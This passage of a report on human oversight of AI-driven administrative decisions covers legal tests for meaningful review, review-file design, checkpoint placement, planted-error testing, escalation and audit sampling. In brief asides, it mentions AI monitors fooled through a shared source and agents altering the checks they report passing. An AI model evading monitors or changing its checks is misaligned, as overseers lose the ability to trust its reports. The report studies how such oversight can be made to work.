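| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | public bodies and companies |
| California, rules on automated decision-making technology | a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | larger businesses |
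| Singapore, framework for agentic AI (2026) | human approval at chosen checkpoints, and audits of whether oversight works | voluntary |

In the UK, a significant decision counts as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate somebody automatically. Ministers can also make regulations on what qualifies as meaningful involvement. The Act also relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions, so organisations may now make most of them if they inform the person, let them make their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

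California's privacy regulator goes into more detail. Under its rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, a person counts as involved only if she meets three conditions:

1. She knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

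If the reviewer fails any of these requirements and the decision is significant, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a job, the business must also give notice, explain the system's logic on request and, in many cases, let people opt out.

Singapore's guidance covers the steps an agent takes in the most detail. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the country's media and technology regulator in January 2026, advises organisations to decide in advance where an agent must stop for approval, such as before an irreversible action. It recommends short, clear approval requests over long logs, and training overseers in how agents typically fail. The guidance has no legal force, but CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported in October that the government was considering further measures.

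A Singapore minister told Parliament in November that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026). The country's public-sector technology agency is building a register of the agents that government bodies use and the officers responsible for them. The register would identify the officer who has to answer for a wrong letter, but that officer may have seen no more of the case than the caseworker did.

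### The caseworker's letter under two of these tests

California's rules don't bind public offices, so this example uses a private lender that assesses borrowers' incomes with the same workflow and has an employee approve the finished letters. She meets the first condition because she understands the letter and knows what it is for, and the third because she can refuse to send it. She fails the second because she never sees the payslip, which is plainly relevant to the decision. Under California's rules, these decisions would count as having no human involvement, even though a person approves each one.

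The relevant test for the benefits office is the GDPR's. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should "consider all the relevant data". The caseworker has the authority, but she can consider only the data in the letter. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, her approval also draws strongly on the amount that step 3 calculated, because she has nothing else to base it on, so a court would probably treat the decision as automated.

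The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect because the score and the loan decision in that case came from two different companies, and the Court wanted to close the gap between them. The benefits office does everything itself, so the claimant already knows whom to ask. A court also probably wouldn't treat the earlier income entry as a decision, because recording an income doesn't evaluate anybody. For that entry, the claimant can rely on other parts of the GDPR, which require personal data to be accurate and give him a right to have mistakes corrected.

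A letter that fails the test can still be lawful, because national law may authorise automated benefit decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. But the office can't count the caseworker as the safeguard and has to offer the claimant a real one, such as a review by somebody who has his documents.

Both tests assess the conditions in which a caseworker works, not how many errors she catches. Their results would be different if the payslip were open beside the letter. But a caseworker who looked at the payslip and overlooked the pay period would probably pass both, and the claimant would still get the wrong amount.

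### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks such rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from several countries. He argues that the policies assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, though research shows that people mostly can't. He also argues that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial system by saying that a person has the final say, and when the system causes harm, that person gets the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

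IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how human review can fail. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch unsuitable recommendations, but many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge them.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

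Green's first claim may be too general. Allegheny County's call workers often went against wrong scores because they could open records that the fault hadn't affected. But this supports oversight only where reviewers have something like those records, and few of the rules above guarantee that.

A well-written rule can remove the legitimacy that Green worries about. Under the SCHUFA judgment and California's definition, an organisation gains nothing from a token reviewer, because the law still treats the decision as automated and the affected person keeps the rights that go with that. The AI Act works similarly. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, and the provider must meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management whether or not somebody checks the output. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements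 are applied.

This reply deals with Green's second claim better than with his first. It prevents an empty review from excusing a bad system, but it doesn't make the review better at finding errors. Improving the review requires measuring how many errors reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways to test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would show that the caseworker had completed her training and had a button to reject the letter, but it would take an experiment with planted errors to show that she can't find a misread payslip. Article 14 doesn't specify which kind of test a provider needs. The draft standard includes a section on testing for automation bias, but even a thorough test of bias would miss the caseworker's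 problem if it gave her evidence she doesn't have in her daily work.

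## What should a reviewer be given, and at which points in the chain?

To stop the wrong letter, the caseworker has to see the payslip, notice that its pay period conflicts with the recorded income, and be able to send the case back before the letter goes out. A full trace would help her see the payslip, but people overlook a lot in long traces. She needs a short *review file* (everything a reviewer receives for one decision), with the evidence arranged so that a mistake shows up as a contradiction or a gap.

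### What belongs in the file

Auditors of SNAP, the US federal programme that helps low-income households buy food, already use something similar when they recheck a random sample of cases. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Worksheet for Quality Control Reviews* (2019) has a row for each element of eligibility, such as wages. In each row, the auditor notes the facts in the case record, the sources that verify them, how reliable those sources are and what is missing. She adds the findings of her own inquiries and marks the row as no error, an agency error or a client error. The form also shows her calculation beside the original caseworker's. A review takes 8.9 hours on average, so an office couldn't do this for every letter, but it can use the same layout.

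A shorter file for everyday decisions could have these items:

| Item | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| The task as the system understood it, beside the original request | A garbled or swapped instruction |
| Source inputs | A misread, outdated or missing document |
| Provenance of each decisive fact | An invented fact, or one from the wrong document |
| Assumptions | A guess that nobody checked |
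| Intermediate results | The wrong rule, a slip in the calculation, a warning lost in a summary |
| Evidence that points the other way | A conflict that the system ignored |
| What the system looked for and didn't find | An omission, or a search that never happened |
| The reviewer's options | An approval given only because there seemed to be no alternative |

*Provenance* is the recorded origin of a fact or figure, down to the document or tool result it came from. It shows when two pieces of evidence come from the same source. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tracking sources that several AI workers share, because a shared source can explain why they all make the same mistake. If the claimant's income appears in two places in the file, the caseworker may take this as confirmation until she sees that both entries came from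 step 1.

The file should keep evidence separate from the system's account of itself. *CredWise* (2026), a design for assessing loans, separates the model's prediction, the text of the lending policy, the results of data analysis and the summary, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake an explanation for a rule. *Information Needs in Code Review* proposes that every item cite the step it came from and that the agent's reasoning be labeled "explanation". If the agent reports that a check passed, the reviewer should also learn who wrote the check and whether the agent changed it between runs. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) consider a result verifiable if somebody can check it with evidence outside the model's own narrative.

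Missing information needs its own line in the reviewer's file because reviewers are bad at noticing it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Together, the AI reviewers he tested caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. A file can make omissions visible by listing what a case of this type should contain. It should also distinguish documents the system searched for but didn't find from those it never looked for, and list search results the system didn't open.

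Some gaps in the evidence should stop the decision. In *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for reviewing recordings of robots at work, a case stays pending if essential evidence is missing. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) has reviewers mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not established, and state what further evidence would settle it. The "not established" option helps a caseworker who would otherwise have to approve or reject.

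### One page for the fortnightly payslip

Suppose the benefit is €300 a week, less half of any income above €300 a week. The claimant earns €800 every two weeks, which step 1 has recorded as weekly income. The caseworker's page might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | New claim for income support, single adult |
| Task as understood | Same |
| Proposed decision | Pay €50 a week |
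| Source | Image of the payslip: "Gross pay €800.00. Period 14–27 February" |
| Decisive fact | Income of €800 a week, from the "gross pay" line |
| Assumption | The payslip covers one week. Source: none |
| Calculation | 300 − (800 − 300) ÷ 2 = 50 |
| Evidence against | The claim form gives an income of "about €400 a week" |
| Not found | A second payslip (searched); confirmation from the employer (not requested) |
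| Effect of a different fact | At €400 a week, the payment would be €250 |
| Options | Approve; correct the income and rerun steps 2 to 5; pay €50 for now and ask the employer; refer to a specialist |

The caseworker could find the mistake in the dates on the payslip, the unsourced assumption, or the claimant's own estimate. She can see from the line about a different fact that the answer is worth €200 a week to the claimant. She can pay the undisputed €50 while she asks, which avoids both a wrong letter and a long delay.

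How the page is filled in matters as much as its layout. If a language model wrote the "assumption" line from its own reasoning, the line might be blank, because a model that has misread a payslip usually doesn't detect that it has made an assumption. Ordinary software can do better by requiring a pay period, with a source, for every income figure. It can then flag a missing source without any understanding of why the source matters. If step 1 had wrongly entered "weekly" and cited the payslip, the payslip image beside the entry would still show two weeks.

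A page like this can't reveal everything. If the claimant has a second job he never mentioned, no document in the file will contradict the recorded income. The page also has to stay short. *Information Needs in Code Review* would leave out whatever the reviewer can already see in the finished work. The template in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents' safety, similarly gives human reviewers only the disputed part of a run, along with the relevant rule, the state of the system before and after, and the reason automated judges disagreed.

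### Critical control points

A *checkpoint* is a point inside the chain where work must stop or pass a test before the next step may use it. Food producers have long used them. A dairy can't establish that its milk is safe by looking at finished cartons, because contaminated milk can look normal, and it can't test every carton, because tested cartons can't be sold. So it also controls the heating.

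The method is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), and FAO's *Food Hygiene (Basic Texts)* contains the description of it that countries use most widely. A *critical control point* is a step at which control is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. APCER, a certification body, lists seven principles, which carry over to the benefits office fairly directly:

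| Principle | Dairy | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse hazards | Bacteria in raw milk | Misread income |
| Find the critical control points | Heating | The handover of income to later steps |
| Set limits | For example, 72 °C for 15 seconds | Amount and pay period both match a document |
| Monitor | Measure temperature and time | Compare every entry with its source |
| Correct | Heat the milk again | Correct the entry and rerun later steps |
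| Keep records | Temperature log | Result of each comparison |
| Verify the system | Test finished milk | Plant errors and sample finished letters |

Finished milk is still tested to check whether the controls work. The Codex food standards published by New Zealand's food regulator, MPI, reserve HACCP plans for significant hazards that general good hygiene doesn't control. An office could likewise rely on clear instructions and required fields to handle most problems, and save its checkpoints for the rest. The analogy is weaker for measurement. A thermometer shows directly whether the milk got hot enough, but no instrument shows whether a system has understood a document, so the office needs to compare the system's work with something the error didn't affect.

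### Where to put a checkpoint

A step deserves a checkpoint if its errors are likely, serious and hard to see later. Reading the payslip meets all three conditions. Clumsy sentences in the letter may be likely, but they aren't serious, and the final review can catch them.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested where to place checks in a chain of four AI agents. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. The researchers altered 346 figures straight after the first step. A program then compared the numbers with reference values, either only at the end or after every handover. Without any check, 60.7% of the altered figures survived into the final report. That share was 58.4% with a check only at the end and 16.2% with checks after every handover. The first checkpoint alone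 flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%.

The experiment exaggerates the importance of timing. The final check could flag an error, but no later step could correct it, so a check at the end had almost no chance of improving the survival rate. In a separate test, a similar program still recognised 67.1% of the altered figures in the finished report, compared with 91.9% straight after the first step. An office that held back every flagged report would therefore have stopped many more errors than one would infer from the 58.4%. Singh and Pawar also planted all their errors before the first checkpoint, which favours that checkpoint. Still, waiting did reduce detection from 92% to 67%. A language model judging the text without any sources also did worse at the end, recognising 51% of the altered figures instead of 72%.

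Catching an error early doesn't guarantee that later steps will use the correction. In 87 of the 266 cases where a checkpoint intervened, the wrong figure was removed but later agents didn't pass on the right one, which left a gap in the report. A checkpoint in the benefits office should therefore rerun the later steps from the corrected entry and confirm that the new letter uses it.

A checkpoint can also be too early. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) points out that a check catches only errors that already exist, so even a perfect one can't prevent a later step from making a new mistake. A check after step 1 would catch the misread payslip but not the wrong rule in step 2. In the benefits workflow, steps 2 and 3 are easy to repeat and the payslip stays on file, so the office can wait until after step 3 and check all three together.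 If step 2 were a week of expensive investigation, checking the income first would make more sense.

*Sherlock* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb for a limited budget, prioritizing checks on the last step, then the first steps, then those that combine many inputs. Singh and Pawar consider the check before their last agent poor value, but that agent only edited the report, and earlier checks had already removed most of the errors. The benefits office still needs its final review because steps 4 and 5 introduce errors of their own.

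The other place for a checkpoint is before any irreversible action, however reliable the earlier steps seem. In the benefits office, this means before the letter goes out, a claim closes or a payment stops. Some American states already do something similar in SNAP by having an experienced reviewer check selected cases after the caseworker's decision but before the benefits go out.

### What a checkpoint catches, and what it costs

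In the earlier illustration, 1,000 claims contained 100 errors, 60 from steps 1 to 3 and 40 from steps 4 and 5. Reviewing only the letters caught 12 of the early errors and 28 of the late ones. Suppose the office adds a checkpoint after step 3 that catches 70% of the early errors:

- The checkpoint catches 0.7 × 60 = 42, which leaves 18.
- The final review catches 20% of those 18, or about 4.
- It still catches 28 of the 40 late errors.

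The total rises from 40 to about 74, assuming the final review finds the same share of the remaining early errors as it did of all early errors. The total would be 70 if the checkpoint caught all 12 errors that the letter would have revealed anyway, and 82 if it caught none of them.

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) cites a state where experienced caseworkers needed just under 5 minutes to check a case for income errors and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. He values their time at $40 an hour. In the comparison below, checking income alone after step 1 takes 5 minutes, and checking income, rule and calculation after step 3 takes 7.5 minutes. Each check catches 70% of the errors it covers.

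| Checkpoint | Reviewer time for 1,000 claims | Errors caught in total | Cost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | – |
| Income only | 83 hours ($3,300) | 51 | about $300 |
| Income, rule and calculation | 125 hours ($5,000) | 74 | about $150 |

The broader check is better value here because the example spreads errors evenly over the steps. Real errors may cluster at a few steps, in which case a narrow check could be better value. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*, advice for states on SNAP errors, suggests comparing reviews by how many errors they fix per hour. $150 is not much to pay to catch an error like the misread payslip, which costs the claimant €200 a week.

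Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a general formula for when checking pays:

break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, c is the time lost to an error that escapes, and R is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds, all in minutes. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly the error rate divided by κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the expected saving is more than the minute it takes. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the break-even error rate is 0.85%. About 6% of the claims in the example have an early error, so the office should check.

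The formula also gives a reason to improve the review file. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and checks for the ideal length of time lets errors through at the break-even rate. Until the system is accurate enough not to need checking, making it more accurate saves her time but doesn't change the rate at which errors escape. A file that makes errors easier to find does lower that rate. If a good page cut κ from 5 minutes to 2, the break-even rate would fall from 0.85% to 0.34%. This depends on a simple model of how people search, and real reviewers may behave differently.

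Reviewers also need to know the system's true error rate. In one experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the system writing the drafts made a tenth as many errors as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. An office that tells its staff how accurate a system is should use rates it has measured on its own cases.

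### Assistants that answer questions about the record

An AI assistant can search a long record in seconds. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, researchers who had one found many more planted errors than those who didn't. The caseworker could ask the assistant where the pay period appears, which other documents mention the employer, or how the payment would change if the income were halved.

But assistants vary widely. In Litvak's test, each system caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, the best systems found over 80% and the weakest under 3%. Three of the stronger systems still missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the subtlest errors. Combining several assistants helps because they find partly different errors, but their false alarms would also add up, and Litvak didn't measure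 those.

An assistant that reads only the system's records can also repeat the chain's mistake, and will confirm that the claimant earns €800 a week. *Information Needs in Code Review* cites evidence that an agent's reasoning can mislead AI systems that check its work. The assistant should therefore have the original documents, and answer by quoting the relevant passage and linking to it. Software can confirm that the quoted words exist, but only a reader can judge whether they support the answer. It is therefore safer to ask the assistant for evidence ("Which dates does the payslip cover?") than for a verdict ("Is the income right?").

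### Monitor, assess, decide, intervene

A reviewer who has found an error still has to act on it. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of four activities, and illustrate it with a radiologist who uses AI to read scans:

1. **Monitor.** She compares the AI's findings with the scan and sees that one is wrong.
2. **Assess risk.** She judges that the error could harm the patient.
3. **Decide.** She chooses to override the AI.
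4. **Intervene.** She changes the report.

The loop then starts again, because an intervention can have its own effects. Other people can also learn from it. A clinical safety officer who sees the same error in many reports may conclude that the hospital should stop using the tool for some patients. In the benefits office, the caseworker would correct one claim and report the payslip format, and whoever maintains step 1 would look for other claims with the same fault.

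Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. The caseworker who sees only the letter doesn't have that information. With a 200-page trace, she might not notice it, and if she didn't know that some employers pay every two weeks, she might misinterpret it. Intervention requires a person who is able and willing to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available.

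To meet these conditions, reviewers first need enough time. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service describes a state whose caseworkers use a two-minute checklist to confirm that they have completed all required steps. This helps catch forgotten steps, but not a misread payslip, because the person or system that misread it still completed the step. The 5 to 7.5 minutes in the SNAP example are a more realistic starting point for checking facts, and an office should time its own reviewers on both easy and difficult cases.

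Reviewers also need skill in the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do the task without AI, so that they remember what a normal case looks like and how cases go wrong. A reviewer also needs the authority to hold a letter, ask for documents and send a case back to step 1, and her manager mustn't penalise her for the delay. Mitchell and colleagues would remove targets that reward a high volume of approvals and wouldn't give the role to anyone who benefits from approvals. Adding reviewers doesn't make up for a lack of skill or authority. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that having two official overseers created a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

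### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

An office can find out whether all this works by planting errors. For the benefits workflow, a test could go like this:

1. Take closed claims whose correct result two experts have confirmed.
2. In some of them, change what step 1 recorded, for example by treating fortnightly pay as weekly.
3. Rerun the later steps, so that the calculation and letter agree with the false entry, as they would after a real mistake.
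4. Mix these claims with unaltered ones in the normal queue, and make sure that no test letter can reach a claimant.
5. Count how many altered claims the reviewers catch and how many unaltered ones they wrongly reject.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, the interval narrows to 63% to 76%. A small test can show that a review hardly works, but it can't distinguish a good review from a slightly better one. An office that plants errors in 2% of claims would need 2,500 claims to plant 50 errors. Planting them more often would be faster, but reviewers would learn to expect errors and would seem more alert than they normally are.

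The choice of errors affects the result as much as their number. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* varied errors from subtle to blatant, and reviewers generally caught more of the blatant ones, so an office could raise or lower its score by choosing easier or harder errors. The mix should reflect the mistakes the office has found in its chain, and include missing documents as well as wrong figures. The office can also test the review file with and without the "evidence against" line. If reviewers catch no more errors with the line, the office should redesign it or drop it.

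When automated checks and people work in sequence, the office should measure them together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the first alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the repair. These delays matter because a claimant can miss his rent if an error is caught but repaired too late.

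Planted errors can only test for mistakes that somebody thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests also recording real defects and whether each was found during review, after review or once the work was in use. This record, however, leaves out errors that nobody has discovered. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors while claimants keep reporting mistakes that the reviewers approved, the planted errors are probably too easy or of the wrong kind.

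Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to pass the test instead of doing the job well. Publishing results by step and type of error, without naming reviewers, would reduce both problems. It would also help identify the cause, since an error that nearly everyone misses is probably due more to the review file than to the reviewers.

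## How can the managed and autonomous tiers be overseen when nobody reads every case?

In the managed and autonomous tiers, most decisions take effect before anyone has read them. Overseers can set the system to escalate some cases to a person, and they can audit a sample of the rest and monitor aggregate figures such as the average payment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention rather than giving commands. Escalation, audits and monitoring can all miss an upstream error. The system may give the misread payslip a high confidence score, an auditor may find nothing wrong with the letter, and one low payment hardly changes the monthly average.

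### Confident mistakes

The simplest escalation rule is to send a case to a person if the system's confidence score falls below a threshold. This works only if wrong cases tend to get low scores. The digits on the fortnightly payslip were legible, so there was no obvious reason for step 1 to get a low score. The scores for the later steps don't measure whether the income was right, so the case would probably never reach the caseworker.

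The way a system produces its scores also affects how many outputs are sent to a person. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight setups of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. The setups differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. All eight agreed with human coders at similar rates, from 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions. But a hypothetical rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the setup.

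| | Default setup | Setup that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human coders | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs sent to a person | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Agreement among the rest | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of all disagreements sent to a person | about 65% | about 2% |

The last row follows from the other three. If an office switched from the default setup to the other one, its accuracy would barely change, but its reviewers would stop receiving nearly all of the doubtful cases.

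This is partly because the score was the model's probability for a topic code at one point in its output, and when reasoning came first, that point could come before the final answer. So the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It also comes from one task and one old model, and no person reviewed the selected outputs. But a real office could make the same scoring mistake without noticing. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found no consistent expectation that organisations report how they select outputs for review.

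Escalating the cases on which several setups disagree would have worked only partly. People would have reviewed 291 of the 1,199 questions. On 191 of the remaining 908 (21%), all eight setups gave the same label but the human coders gave a different one. Some of these disagreements may be the coders' mistakes, but agreement between versions of one model is weak evidence that their label is right.

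### How much review a target requires

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask how many cases people must review for the AI and its reviewers together to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, applied the clinical standard, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Verdicts with scores below a threshold would go to a clinician.

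The reliability of the arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and then tested it on the other half. A system qualified at a target of 76% if the lower 95% confidence bound on R was at least 76%.

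Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance that a right verdict scores higher than a wrong one | 68% | 60% |
| Cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Right among cases nobody reviews | about 84% | about 78% |
| Lowest h at which the system still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

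Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so an office can't use an accuracy ranking to work out how many reviewers it will need. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values and could qualify only by sending every case to a person.

Even with the better scores, about 16% of the Claude verdicts that nobody would have reviewed were wrong. The target was also low for this kind of work, since it allows almost one wrong result in four. At a target of 85%, people would have had to review more than 90% of each system's cases.

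The main weakness is the value of h. No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They acknowledge this and report how low h could fall before each system failed. For upstream errors, h depends on what reviewers can see. Suppose the benefits system is right in 80% of its escalated cases, and a caseworker who sees only the letters catches a fifth of the errors. Then h is 84%, and R can't rise above that, however many of these cases the office sends her, unless the unreviewed cases are more reliable.

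### AI reviewers and escalation by risk

Another approach is to have AI agents review each other's work and call in a person for serious cases. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for medical questions. The system assigns up to six agents to three tiers, modelled on how nurses, doctors and specialists share work. Each agent reports the case's risk, its own confidence and reasoning, and whether the case should go to a higher tier. One agent's recommendation is enough to start an escalation, but the next tier can refuse it. Higher tiers accepted 85% of the escalations from the first tier and 70% of those from the second. A final agent combines all the opinions.

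The system did better than the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. Removing the first-tier agents reduced performance the most, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. These results fit the earlier evidence for checking a chain near its start.

The system sent cases for human review more often when its agents were confident, mostly in cases they had rated as high or critical risk. A rule based on risk has an advantage over one based on doubt because a person can still review a confident mistake. The benefits office could send every cut of more than €100 a week to a caseworker, whatever the confidence score. But this rule would also miss the claimant with the fortnightly payslip, because he is making a new claim and his wrong payment of €50 looks like a modest award rather than a loss of €200.

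Six doctors also worked through 20 triage cases, choosing whom to treat and how. The AI system alone got 8 right (40%), and the doctors alone averaged 52%. With the doctors' feedback, the system got 12 right (60%), and the feedback didn't make any of its correct answers wrong. The result is encouraging, but the study was very small, and because the doctors assessed all 20 cases, it doesn't show whether the system would have escalated the right ones. The doctors agreed moderately on whether human oversight had been necessary, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, lists when escalation is necessary as a question for future research.

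Adding AI reviewers helps less if they all read the same material. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every method that reliably fooled the monitors depended on a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best equally safe voting rule.

A better rule for the payslip would therefore compare sources. The claim form gives an income of about €400 a week, but step 1 recorded €800. The rule would send any case where the two figures differ by more than 25% to a person, however confident the system was.

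### What a clean sample proves

Even good escalation rules leave some cases unread, and auditing a random sample of them is the most direct way to estimate how many of those decisions are wrong. If a share p of cases contain an error, the chance that n random cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. An office that audits 299 random cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

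But this holds only if the audit catches every error. If auditors detect a share d of the errors and the error rate is p, the chance of a clean audit of n cases is (1 − d × p)ⁿ, so a clean result sets an upper limit only on d × p. With a detection rate of 40%, 299 clean cases show that the error rate is below 2.5%.

| Auditors detect | Upper limit on the error rate after 299 clean cases | Clean cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
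|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 427 |
| 40% | 2.5% | 748 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |

Suppose step 1 misreads 2% of incomes, no other step makes mistakes, and auditors who read only the letters catch a fifth of the misreadings. If they checked 299 cases, they would have about a 30% chance of finding no errors. The office might then report an error rate below 1% when the true rate was 2%.

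The arithmetic also assumes that cases are independent. If one employer's payslips cause most of the errors, the errors cluster, and a sample drawn from only a few employers gives the office less information than its size suggests. Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating the uncertainty by cluster, such as by patient or customer, when cases are related.

The sample must also cover all the cases the office wants to describe. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the default setup's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though no labels changed. An audit that leaves out escalated or disputed claims would likewise make the system look better than it is.

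### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations would like to move a system to a looser tier once its reviewers rarely change its decisions, but the override rate leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. In the earlier benefits example, reviewers who saw only the letters caught 40 of the 100 errors in 1,000 claims, so they overrode about 4% of the decisions while nearly 10% contained an error. A manager who took the 4% as the error rate would underestimate it by more than half.

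The problem gets worse if the override rate decides the promotion. Suppose the office promotes any system whose reviewers override fewer than 5% of its decisions:

| Reviewers catch | Override rate | Errors missed per 1,000 claims | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1% | 90 | Yes |
| 40% | about 4% | 60 | Yes |
| 70% | about 7% | 30 | No |

Whether a system passes depends partly on how good its reviewers are, because poor reviewers override fewer of its errors. If the office improves its review file and the caseworkers start catching misread incomes, the override rate rises, and a manager might conclude that the system has become worse. If a system is promoted by mistake, reviewers no longer read most of its cases, so they make hardly any overrides that could correct the mistake.

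The office can use the override rate to estimate the true error rate if it also knows what share of errors reviewers catch, which it can measure, for example, by planting errors. If reviewers correctly override 4% of decisions and catch 40% of errors, the true error rate is about 4% ÷ 0.4 = 10%. The office must first subtract mistaken overrides, and the estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

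Official guidance can cause the same confusion. Yorke describes a UK government testing framework that gives an example threshold: reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The benefits letters would pass easily, since reviewers accept about 96% of them.

### Auditing from the payslip forward

The evidence for a promotion should come from a random sample that auditors check from the source documents forward:

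1. Draw claims at random from all finished cases, including those that nobody has reviewed.
2. Give the auditor the payslips, the claim form and the regulations, but not the letter or the system's entries.
3. Have her record the income and the pay period, choose the rule, and compute the payment.
4. Compare each of her results with the system's result at the same step.
5. Have a second person settle the differences, since the auditor may be the one who is wrong.

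An auditor who starts from the letter will look for the payslip only if she already suspects the income is wrong. If she starts from the payslip, she has to write down the pay period, and the comparison then reveals both the conflict and the step that went wrong. A correct final payment based on a wrong income counts as a fault, even though this claimant lost nothing.

Such audits can take a long time. A full quality review in the American food-aid programme takes 8.9 hours, so reviewing 299 cases that way would take about 2,660 hours. The broader of the quick checks discussed earlier takes 7.5 minutes per case, or about 37 hours in total. The quick check will miss more errors, so the office should measure the check's detection rate and use the matching row of the sampling table. Reviewers can still be wrong when they work without the system's answer, as the heart-sound experiment showed.

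### Which totals reveal an upstream error

Totals take little effort to monitor, and in the autonomous tier they are often the first thing people see. Whether people can spot an error in them depends mostly on how finely the office breaks them down.

Suppose 1,000 claimants a month receive an average of €200 a week, with a standard deviation of €100. Chance alone typically moves the monthly average by about €3 (100 ÷ √1,000). If step 1 doubles the recorded income of 20 claimants and each loses €200 a week, the average falls by €4, which is hard to distinguish from chance. But if all 20 work for one employer with 25 claimants, the average for that employer falls by €160, when chance would explain about €20. (These figures are invented.)

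| What the office watches | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
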